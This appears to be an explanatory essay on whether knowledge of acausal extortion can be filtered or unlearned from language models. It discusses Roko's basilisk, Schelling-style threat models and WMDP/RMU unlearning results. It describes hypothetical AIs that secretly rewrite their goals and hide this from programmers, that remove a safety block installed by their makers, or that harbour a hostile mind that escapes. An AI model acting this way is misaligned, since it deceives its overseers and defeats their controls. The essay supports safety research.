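# Can knowledge of acausal extortion be removed from AI models? Evidence from filtering and unlearning hazardous knowledge

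## Acausal extortion and the proposal to keep it out of a model's knowledge

Acausal extortion is a threat that influences its target only because the target predicts the threatener, with no message passing between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and most writing about it is on web forums where people discuss the long-run risks of artificial intelligence. Many of them think nobody could make such a threat work on a human. Some are less sure about advanced AI systems, which may one day predict other agents far better than people can. A few have suggested that AI systems should not learn about these threats, or at least should not dwell on them.

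The proposal is only useful if the model stays ignorant. Researchers have tried to remove other dangerous knowledge, mainly about biological weapons and hacking, from language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and their results offer some evidence of how long such removal lasts. Nobody appears to have published a similar attempt with acausal extortion, so the results from biology and hacking are only indirect evidence about it.

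### Playing against a copy

The reasoning behind such threats is easiest to see in a friendlier case. In a prisoner's dilemma two players, who cannot talk to each other, each choose to cooperate or defect. Take these payoffs for the player whose choices the rows show:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

Two players get 1 point each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect, so both prefer mutual cooperation. But each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same information, in a sealed room far away. Both players will then make the same decision.

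Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should weigh only what its action causes. The player's choice can't affect the copy in the other room, so CDT treats the chance that the copy cooperates as a fixed number, p. Cooperating is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and defecting is worth p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p. Defecting is worth one point more for every value of p. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and both get 0. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on the thought experiment of that name, attributes this result to a tacit assumption in CDT that the two choices are independent except where one causes the other.

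Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, treating the choice itself as evidence about what else is true. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates if the player cooperates, and b the probability that it cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2a − 1 and defecting has an expected payoff of 2b, so the player should cooperate under EDT whenever a − b is greater than ½. With an exact copy, a is 1 and b is 0, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. If the copy is imperfect and matches the player's choice three times in four, whichever choice that is, the two options tie, and any better match favours cooperation.

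The EDT player is reasoning acausally, which means choosing an action partly because of what it implies about the choices of agents one cannot causally affect. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* extends the idea to agents who are not copies and may want very different things. They only need to predict each other well, whether by knowing each other's source code, simulating each other, or working out what any powerful agent with certain goals would do. They might live too far apart for light to travel between them, or one might live in the other's future. EDT is one of several decision theories that allow acausal reasoning. Forum writers more often have in mind the "logical" decision theories, including timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), which consider the logical connections between agents as well as their effects on each other.

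### A threat that nobody sends

An ordinary blackmailer has to communicate a demand to the target. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually costs the threatener something, so he has to make it plausible that he would do it. Prediction matters here too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener who expects a refusal will not make the threat, and that a target who expects to be punished for refusing is more inclined to give in.

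Acausal extortion works only through the target's prediction of what the extortionist will do. The Alignment Forum article gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Alice lives first and knows Bob's source code, which has him do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Bob never communicates with her, but she can predict his behavior from the code, and if she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. If Bob used CDT, he would treat Alice's choice as settled and use no resources to punish her for it, and Alice would see that in the code. The threat therefore works only if Bob treats his decision and Alice's as linked, much as the copies' decisions were linked in their two rooms.

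Alice works out for herself who Bob is, what he wants and what he will do if he does not get it, whereas an ordinary blackmail victim would read all this in a letter. Ignorance therefore looks attractive as a defence, because a target who never works these things out has, in a sense, never read the threat.

The best-known case is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a user named Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Roko argued that a future superintelligence with humanity's interests at heart might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would lead people to give more money, making a good outcome more likely. Roko thought people who had considered the argument were the most likely targets, because they were better placed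 to simulate the AI's code, and he concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The ban backfired as other websites took up the story, which had reached the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd* by 2014. The coverage often falsely implied that LessWrong's users believed the argument, which most of them had rejected.

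In 2010, before deleting the post, Yudkowsky left an angry comment containing an early form of the proposal to rely on ignorance, applied to people rather than AI models. He told Roko not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering blackmail, because only that could give them a motive to follow through on the blackmail. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version, but had worried that some repaired version might be dangerous and saw no benefit to anybody in spreading such ideas.

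### Who has proposed it for AI

Yudkowsky's version for machines is *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend). It lists four things that could go wrong if an AI tries to model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences. One is that the AI might in effect run a hostile superintelligence inside itself, which then escapes. Another is that it might simulate the civilisation's inhabitants in such detail that it wrongs them, which the entry calls mindcrime. A third is that it might come to believe it is probably living in a simulation, where the simulator decides what is true about its surroundings.

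The remaining item is blackmail. The AI works out what a paperclip maximiser (a stock example of a powerful AI with one pointless goal) would do. It concludes that the maximiser will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals so as to fill the universe with paperclips, and hides the change from its programmers. The AI's makers may have done everything else right, but the AI still goes wrong because it thought about an agent that may be nowhere near it.

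A commenter under a LessWrong post, *For limited superintelligences epistemic exclusion is harder*, described how the simulation worry can turn into a threat. In the example, a superintelligence elsewhere, called EGBERT, has made a trillion simulations of TOM, an AI on Earth. If TOM comes to suspect this, it may conclude that it is far more likely to be a simulation than the original, and that it had better do what EGBERT wants. The commenter gave the example in order to attack it, and the objections concern whether such threats work at all. The example puts pressure on TOM only if TOM believes that EGBERT exists, has made the copies, and wants something in particular.

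Yudkowsky proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He argues that no known task requires such thinking, at least for an AI with limited jobs and no mandate to run the world on its own judgement. He grants that the exclusion would take some engineering. A sufficiently capable AI would naturally run into the question of aliens, for example while considering the Fermi paradox (why nobody has seen signs of aliens in so large a universe), and its designers would have to stop it from pursuing the question. The entry adds that the danger would be reduced if the AI were unable either to model a dangerous other mind or to consider logical decision theories at all.

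The first reply beneath the entry is a sceptical comment about the hostile mind that breaks out, but part of it applies to blackmail too. The commenter argues that by the time an AI has enough computing power for any of this to matter, it will also be thinking about how to think. Its safety will then depend on whether it judges its own robustness correctly, a problem developers have to solve anyway. The proposal's defender answers that the worry is about a highly intelligent AI whose preferences restrict it to a fraction of what it could do. Such a system could be in trouble if it contained a smaller, hostile mind without those limits. So even on the defender's account, the case for the exclusion is strongest for one kind of AI, and today's language models are not obviously of that kind.

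Lukas Finnveden's suggestion is more cautious and much less specific. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects on preparing for powerful AI, he notes that acausal decision theories highlight a risk of learning too much. He cites, among others, Daniel Kokotajlo's post on "commitment races", in which agents hurry to commit themselves before they find out what others have done. Finnveden writes that if AI progress suddenly speeds up, knowledge about distant civilisations could grow quickly, so it could be wise to work out beforehand which information "we" should be happy to learn as soon as possible and which calls for precautions. He does not propose withholding any particular text from AI models. His project would come before a filter, since the people building the filter would need its results to know what to look for.

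The proposal closest to present-day language models is a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support. Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper asked for money to research how AI systems handle acausal situations. The funded part would be based at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They list preventing aligned AIs from "learning and/or revealing" harmful information related to acausal interactions as a direction they might add or move to later. Their only example is a policy for how AI systems should handle user requests in the relevant areas, which addresses revealing the information but not learning it.

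Their main plan is almost the opposite. They want to write good training data on decision theory and add it to the corpus, because they worry that training will push AI systems towards CDT by accident, partly because most reinforcement learning with several agents rewards CDT-like behaviour. They also worry that a CDT-like system will then favour successors that reason as it does. They expect such systems to be easier to exploit acausally and worse at cooperating. A later update mentions 10 to 15 draft blog posts meant to make acausal research more accessible, which would presumably end up in training data too.

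Opinions differ on what would be lost by keeping a model ignorant of the topic. Yudkowsky thinks a limited AI loses nothing useful by never considering distant minds. Nguyen and her colleagues think that handling acausal interactions well could multiply the value humanity produces, and that handling them badly could lose all of humanity's resources. The two views are compatible only if the goal is a model that reasons well about copies and predictors but lacks some narrower body of harmful information, which nobody has yet defined.

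### What "keeping it out" could mean

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, using a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous corpus of web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the piece of text that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely. Most of the model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A human rater, another model, or a test of whether the code runs scores them, and the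 training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often mix and repeat these later stages, and someone who downloads a model with public weights can train it further.

Pretraining filtering removes selected text from the corpus before a model is first trained on it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge, although its weights can still hold most of what it needs to produce that knowledge. Unlearning usually involves a forget set, the text whose content should be lost, and a retain set, the text on which performance should be preserved.

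With these stages in view, the proposals come apart into three different things that a developer might do:

- Keep the text out of training. The model never reads about acausal extortion, or unlearning brings it to something like that state later. This is the "learning" half of the Manifund item.
- Train the model to decline to think about the subject. This is nearest to what Yudkowsky describes, although his entry is about designing an AI's thinking and does not mention training text.
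- Train the model to decline to tell users about it. This is the "revealing" half.

The three are easy to confuse because each can produce the same polite non-answer in a chat. Only keeping the text out concerns what the model knows. The other two concern its disposition, or what it tends to do in a situation. Developers would most likely instil that through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, without removing the knowledge.

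These differences matter a great deal for resisting extortion. A model that won't discuss the subject with users can still reason through Alice's position in private, so its silence doesn't protect it. It might help users, though. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that about once a month the site gets a new user who is frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it, and that no amount of explanation seems to satisfy them. A chatbot that handled the subject with care could spare some of these people a few weeks of distress. That is a good reason for a policy on user requests, but it is separate from protecting the model.

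A model that declines to think about acausal extortion would have some protection if the habit held. But to steer away from distant blackmailers, the model has to recognise when a line of thought is heading towards them, and for that it probably needs some idea of what they are. Keeping text about the subject out of the training data avoids this difficulty, and the biology and hacking experiments are most directly relevant to this version of the proposal.

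### Three tests of whether a removal lasts

Even if a developer has kept acausal extortion out of a model's knowledge and the model can't answer questions about it, the idea could come back in three ways. Each suggests a way to test whether the removal holds.

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge through further training. Someone might restore the knowledge deliberately by fine-tuning the model on forum posts about Roko's basilisk. A company might also restore it accidentally by fine-tuning the model on philosophy papers to make a better tutor, if a few of the papers discuss prediction and blackmail. Researchers measure a removal's resistance to relearning, called tamper resistance, by how much further training is needed before the knowledge returns.

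Another test is in-context exposure, which supplies the removed knowledge in the prompt, in a retrieved document or in another agent's message, without changing the weights. A user might paste in an encyclopaedia article, or the model might open one while searching the web for an unrelated task. The idea is then available to the model for the rest of that session. The result depends on how much the model can do with material it has just read. A model that reads well may need only a page or two to use the idea, even if it has never read about the subject before.

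The last is re-derivation, reaching a removed idea by reasoning from knowledge that was kept. LessWrong's *Epistemic exclusion*, a wiki entry on building an AI that never models some chosen part of the world, gives the example of a very good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. They might also have to ignore the trick of adding up a number's digits to see whether it is divisible by nine, at least whenever they saw 333 written down. It is also unclear what they should do if asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), since the answer is 333. The more general concern in the entry is that an AI under pressure to predict everything else accurately would build something that was technically not the forbidden model but served the same purpose.

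*For limited superintelligences epistemic exclusion is harder* describes a scenario in which exposure and re-derivation work together. An AI slightly smarter than its makers, with Yudkowsky's block in place, reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a novella in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed replies suggest that he may be somewhere beyond Earth. The AI sees a likeness to its own position, since it too has to check who is really on the other end. While thinking this over, it notices that its mind goes strangely blank around distant superintelligences. It reasons that its makers probably installed the block for its own good, but that a distant superintelligence might have already reached it, installed the block and be posing as its makers. The AI therefore feels obliged to remove the block and look. The paper acknowledges that this is one scenario and that there are obvious objections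 to generalising from it. The scenario still illustrates the problem, because *True Names* is an ordinary work of science fiction that a filter for writing on acausal extortion would probably let through.

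## When ignorance of a threat protects its target

A threat is useless against someone who never learns of it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the example of a parent who threatens to give a crying child something to cry about. The threat has no effect if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspected that children sometimes know this.

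For a threat to work, the target must know what is being demanded as well as the penalty. A witness in custody may guess that a gang will hurt him over his testimony, but nobody can frighten him into a particular lie without telling him what to say. The target also needs some reason to believe the threat, such as seeing a loaded gun rather than just hearing one mentioned.

Ignorance protects the target only if the threatener knows that the message isn't getting through. Otherwise he may make the threat, get nothing for it and feel obliged to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to look as if they can't take in any messages, by catching no one's eye, ignoring the jeers and acting as if they can't tell one rioter from another.

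The secret ballot protects voters even when they have heard the threat. A voter can't prove how he voted, so punishment couldn't depend on his vote, and there is no point in threatening him. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters were allowed to show their ballots, a thug could force them to.

None of these threats is acausal, but one of Schelling's examples comes close. Someone is holding a bear by the tail, and both would be better off if the bear could promise not to attack and the person could let go. If the bear chooses sensibly among the options it sees but can't work out what the person would choose, the person has to propose the deal before the bear can accept it. A cleverer bear could work out the proposal alone. Acausal extortion involves no message, so it can only influence an agent that is good at this sort of reasoning.

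Like Alice with Bob, the target has to work out the whole threat for itself, including that the threatener would carry it out. Reading about the subject presumably makes this easier, so keeping such text away from an AI model might help.

### A simple model of when a threat pays

This model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A threatener is deciding whether to adopt a policy of punishing a target that doesn't comply. Let g be the threatener's gain if the target complies, k the cost of carrying out the threat, and q the probability that the target complies. The policy pays if

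q·g > (1 − q)·k,

which is the same as q > k/(g + k).

The term k appears only on the refusal side because, as *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out, nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. In this respect, a threat is less burdensome to its maker than a promise, which is most burdensome when it works.

With g = 100 and k = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the threatener can fail 19 times in 20 and still come out slightly ahead. Ordinary extortion often requires a higher chance of compliance. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes someone with a button that destroys another person's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, who demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By the formula above, she needs a one-in-three chance of compliance. If the victim has a button that would destroy $2,000 of her money, and is certain to use it in reply, her cost rises to $2,500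 and she needs a chance of about 71%. A distant threatener might not face such retaliation.

An acausal threat succeeds only if the target models the threatener well enough to work out the threat, and then gives in. Let m be the probability that the target works out the threat, and y the probability that it gives in once it has. The probability of both is q = m·y. The table starts with a threat worth making and changes one number at a time.

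| Situation | m | y | q | Expected gain, q·g | Expected cost, (1 − q)·k | Does the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 10 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Knowledge removed | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 | 4.95 | No |
| Policy of refusing | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% | 1 | 4.95 | No |
| Knowledge removed, then regained | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 10 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Policy of refusing, with complete knowledge | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 2 | 4.9 | No |

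Removing the knowledge and refusing to give in work equally well at first, but only refusal still protects the target if the knowledge returns. Since m can't be more than 1, q can't be more than y, so once y is below 4.8%, no amount of reading can make the threat worthwhile. A target with m below 4.8% is also safe, even if it would always give in, but m can jump when the target opens a web page about the threat. y is part of the target's disposition and doesn't automatically rise with knowledge, though later training could weaken a habit of refusing. A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the related point that people can understand an exotic decision theory in great depth without acting on it.

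Higher stakes make partial protection much less useful. If g is 1,000 rather than 100, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the threat is worth making in every row of the table. Against a threatener with a lot to gain and very little to lose, m or y has to be close to zero. An agent that refuses on principle might get y that low, but m would be that low only if the model stayed ignorant through every document and conversation it came across.

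It also matters whom the threatener would punish. The model so far assumes that it punishes everyone who doesn't comply, including those who never worked out the threat. Roko's imagined AI was more selective and punished people who had known about the risks. If a threatener punishes only targets that understood the threat and refused, the condition becomes

m·y·g > m·(1 − y)·k,

and m cancels out. With y = 0.2, the threatener expects to gain 20 and lose 4 for each target that understands, so the policy pays however rare such targets are. An ignorant target is under no pressure and faces no punishment. But the threat is still there, and the target's protection ends on the day it learns enough. With y = 0.02 the threatener expects to gain 2 and lose 4.9, so it has no reason to adopt the policy at all.

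### Can a target choose not to know?

A threatener that can predict its targets may also predict that some of them will avoid learning about the threat, and it might treat this deliberate ignorance as refusal. Schelling describes a motorist who enters a busy junction without looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman may take him for a fool and let him go, but would have to ticket a driver who had plainly seen the signal and ignored it. This works only if the policeman doesn't realise that the motorist looked away on purpose.

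An AI model's ignorance is usually its developers' choice. The model doesn't know what they kept from it, so a threat to punish ignorant models puts no pressure on it. The threat could only pressure the developers, who would have to foresee it and give in by leaving the text in the training data. Developers are human, and there are good reasons to doubt that acausal threats work on humans. This argument is weaker if developers hand the decision to AI systems that know about acausal extortion.

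It is harder for a target to convince a threatener that it has forgotten a threat than that it never knew of it. Schelling remarks, while discussing mediators, that no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something. A model that never read about the threat is in a better position than one whose developers tried to erase that knowledge afterwards, because a threatener who could inspect the second model's weights might find most of the knowledge still there.

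Being predictable might help an ignorant model. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see its commitments and has to work around them. An ignorant model could be in this position, like the soldier who shows the crowd that nothing is getting through. But the same analysis finds no clear winner when both sides predict each other perfectly. The target might be committed to refusing, so the threatener makes no threat, but it is just as plausible that the threatener is committed to punishing and the target sees this and gives in.

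### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The model assumes that the threatener punishes refusal. Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt this in a 2014 statement, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. The most obvious reason, which also applied to Bob, is that under CDT, punishing people for choices they have already made wastes resources.

Yudkowsky didn't think this settled the matter. Many people reject the conclusion that rational agents must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and he had proposed a decision theory that challenges it. If blackmail has the same formal structure, most arguments for cooperating in the dilemma also weaken this first reason for thinking the threat is empty.

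The other obstacle Yudkowsky saw is that the target knows too little. A blackmailer does best if the target believes the threat and gives in, while the blackmailer never uses any resources on punishment. This is like a player in the prisoner's dilemma who persuades the other to cooperate and then defects. To rule this out, the target would need very strong knowledge of how the blackmailer makes decisions. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even if they tried. Two AI systems with detailed knowledge of each other might manage it, but he couldn't see why the target would make the effort to give its blackmailer a reason to follow through.

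One commenter objected that the AI might still think punishment worthwhile if carrying it out made people slightly more likely to cooperate, and their cooperation made the AI slightly more likely to exist. In the model, this is a threatener with a small q and an enormous g. The arithmetic is fine, but the objection doesn't deal with Yudkowsky's second obstacle, because the AI could get the same benefit with fewer resources by only seeming committed to punishment. The objection requires people's behaviour to depend on whether the AI really punishes, which it can't if they have no way to tell.

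Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, takes the opposite view, that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining because the other parties in effect observe an agent's thoughts and act on what they find. The two views are compatible if they describe agents of different abilities. Agents that can observe each other's thoughts can't bluff, but a weaker agent that vaguely imagines a stronger one can easily be fooled, or can fool itself.

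Bluffing complicates the case for ignorance. A bluffer never incurs k, so it benefits from any chance of compliance. But it can exploit only targets that understand enough to notice the threat but not enough to recognize the bluff. Either complete ignorance or a thorough understanding would therefore protect a target from a bluffer.

Much of the writing about Roko's basilisk consists of arguments that it doesn't work. A filter for the topic would remove these arguments too, but it might miss a joke or passing mention that conveys the basic idea. The model could then be more vulnerable to the threat than one trained on the whole discussion. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model. Yudkowsky would probably still be wary of leaving the rebuttals in. He was reluctant to write his own because it might help somebody repair the idea, and he withheld some further obstacles to it.

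More knowledge could also make a target less willing to give in. The formula q = m·y leaves this out because it treats the two probabilities as separate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that an agent using EDT or a similar theory should consider whether refusing makes threats against it less likely. If the link is strong enough, the agent should refuse even when giving in looks less harmful. A CDT agent lacks this reason to refuse and would give in to a sufficiently credible threat. Teaching an AI model about acausal reasoning could therefore both raise m and lower y, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

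### Why reassurance about humans may not cover AI

The usual reassurance to worried people is that m is practically zero for humans. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take an enormous brain. Raemon would want a planet-sized one, and a long time to think about moral philosophy, before trying it. A person vaguely imagining a future AI is nowhere near that level of detail. On this view, humans already have the protection that developers would be trying to give models by removing text.

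The first commenter under the post agrees about humans but is "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", whether or not the AI has good values. The commenter is almost certainly Wei Dai, since he describes his own aims by quoting Dai (2018), *Beyond astronomical waste*, an essay on how people might affect universes larger than ours. He objects that an argument based on the limits of human brains doesn't apply to minds without those limits. His objection removes the usual reason for dismissing acausal extortion of an advanced AI, but it doesn't show that such extortion would work.

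Dai wants AI systems to help with the topic rather than avoid it. He thinks fully understanding it requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligent AI. He also wants AI systems' competence in philosophy to keep pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes. Removing acausal reasoning from a model would make it worse at one of the subjects on which Dai most wants its help.

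Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems related to acausal trade, is less worried. In his essay *Acausal Normalcy*, he argues that the subject contains no powerful information hazard (knowledge that is harmful to have) if people reason about it clearly and carefully. Friends had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames how writers have framed the subject, especially their fixation on the worst possible trades with a single hostile partner.

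Critch thinks that distant civilisations would mostly reach agreement through short arguments about each other, since running simulations is expensive. He recommends a result called Payor's lemma, which shows how such an argument can avoid going round in circles. Write □x for "x can be proved", and let x be "both sides keep the agreement". Suppose the two sides' policies guarantee that

□(□x → x) → x.

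In words, they keep the agreement if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would lead them to keep it. The lemma is that x then follows. If x is true, □x → x is trivially true, so a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x. By the policies, that leads to x. This proves □x → x, so the policies give x itself, without either side having to simulate the other.

Critch thinks the parties to such arguments would do better to settle on norms that many civilisations could accept than to bargain one by one. He expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, including a rule against interfering with another civilisation without its consent. Civilisations could also refuse certain kinds of trade. Extortion would work poorly in such a society, much as it does among people who punish blackmailers.

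Critch's argument is less comforting for an AI model than for a worried reader. He doubts that AI systems would automatically discover these norms and obey them. And if short arguments can replace simulations, a good reasoner may not need vast computing power to understand a distant threatener. One anxious commenter under Raemon's post said the essay made the idea scarier for roughly this reason. Raemon calls the topic unsettled and has heard arguments that superintelligences would use neither proofs nor simulations. If Critch is right, though, the sensible thing is to teach a model to reason carefully about the subject, because his reassurance applies only to careful reasoners.

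### Learning too soon and committing too soon

*The Commitment Races problem* gives a more general reason to worry about what an agent learns and when. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins because the other then has to swerve.

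When agents learn about each other by reasoning, the order in which each one learns things is the order that matters. Such an agent gives in to commitments it already knows about. But if it hasn't yet learned of a rival's commitment, it can still make its own, and the rival may have to adapt. So an agent has an advantage if it commits while it is still ignorant of its rival's commitment.

Kokotajlo regards this as a problem, because agents in a hurry make bad commitments. He imagines two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought, to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical definitions of a fair split, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

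This is also a reason for caution about the policy of refusing, which looked robust in the table. A developer who trains a model never to give in has to decide what counts as extortion, possibly long before anyone understands the agents the model might deal with. If the definition is too broad, the model could treat a fair offer as a threat. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) adds that agents can deal with basic contingencies by making their commitments conditional on what they later discover, but they still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Their demands can still turn out to be incompatible.

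Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems, because an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by changing its own code, and some AI systems might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big, although in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to be thinking about.

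Knowledge can cause harm even when nobody is making threats. Chi Nguyen, one of the applicants for the Manifund grant, gives an example of risk sharing. Suppose two people each have $100, and a coin toss will decide which of them loses it all. If they agree beforehand to split what is left, each is sure to have $50, which anyone who dislikes risk will prefer to an even chance of $100 or nothing. But if one of them learns the result before signing, she will want the agreement only if she is going to lose her money. If the other person knows that she has looked, he will refuse to sign, and they will lose a deal that would have helped them both.

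In everyday life, she might be tempted to cheat by looking in secret, since the harm comes from the other person knowing that she looked. Nguyen thinks, without spelling out the details, that cheating like this would be very hard in acausal cooperation because the other party would predict it. People with powerful AI systems might then destroy valuable opportunities to cooperate by learning too much too quickly. At worst, they could end up in a conflict.

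Her example supports a different kind of ignorance from the one a filter for acausal extortion would provide. In her example, the harmful information is the result of the coin toss. For an AI, the equivalent might be a discovery about how powerful its own civilisation is compared with others, which it could find in an astronomy paper that never mentions blackmail. The AI would need to understand acausal cooperation well enough to make the deal before it found this out. A filter that removed the theory but kept the astronomy could leave the model unable to make the deal before learning the information that ruins it.

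## Unlearning after training and how quickly the knowledge returns

The surest way to remove something from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch without the relevant text, but this is rarely practical. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training chip). Unlearning is meant to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

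### Forgetting Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books with about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning. They believed their method was the first effective unlearning technique for models that generate text.

The obvious way to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, running training backwards so that each step makes the next word less likely, works badly because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". If a sentence names Ron as one of Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less likely just leads the model to switch to "Hermione".

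Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to replace each prediction with the one that a model would make if it had never read the books. They combined two ways of estimating it. In one, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it brought up Hogwarts at the slightest excuse. The words whose scores rose in this copy were probably the ones that depended on the books. If v is the list of scores that a model gives to every possible next word, then

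v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

where "reinforced" is the copy with extra training and α is a positive number. The formula marks down the words whose scores rose and leaves the others alone.

For the other method, Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then fine-tuned the model to make those same predictions when given the real text.

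After unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability it gave "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to about zero in 120 training steps. Its scores on seven standard tests of other abilities fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

They described the knowledge as effectively erased, although they expected the technique to work less well on non-fiction and textbooks. A reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), claimed in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter was harder than they had reported. The caveat about non-fiction seems important for acausal extortion. A program can easily replace the term "Roko's basilisk", but much of the argument uses ordinary words about predicting, choosing and punishing, which have no generic substitutes.

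### Removing hazardous biology and hacking

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing the most dangerous knowledge, experts wrote questions about things that lead up to it, resemble it or form part of it. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right.

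Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions, withheld as too sensitive to publish, to check whether the public questions were a good stand-in for them. A model scored about the same on the withheld and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect of unlearning was not limited to the public questions.

Their unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one fairly early layer, which gives the later layers little usable information.

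To do this, the training program picks a random direction u at the start and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two losses, which are measures of how far the model is from what the developers want:

L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here M_old(t) is the original model's activations for text t, and M_new(t) is those of the model being changed. The double bars measure the size of the difference. The forget loss is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, which carries no information about the text. The retain loss is small when harmless text produces almost the same activations as before, and α sets the weight of this loss. An earlier version of the method pushed the activations in a carefully chosen direction, but Li and colleagues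 found that the benefit came from making them very large, so a random direction worked just as well.

The forget set contained biology papers and passages from GitHub about hacking, and the retain set contained Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models with public weights. The general knowledge scores in the table are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

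| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These are impressive results for a procedure that takes so little compute, but the averages obscure some loss of ordinary knowledge in subjects close to the target. Zephyr's score on ordinary virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and its score on ordinary computer security fell from 65% to 45%. College biology lost only about five points.

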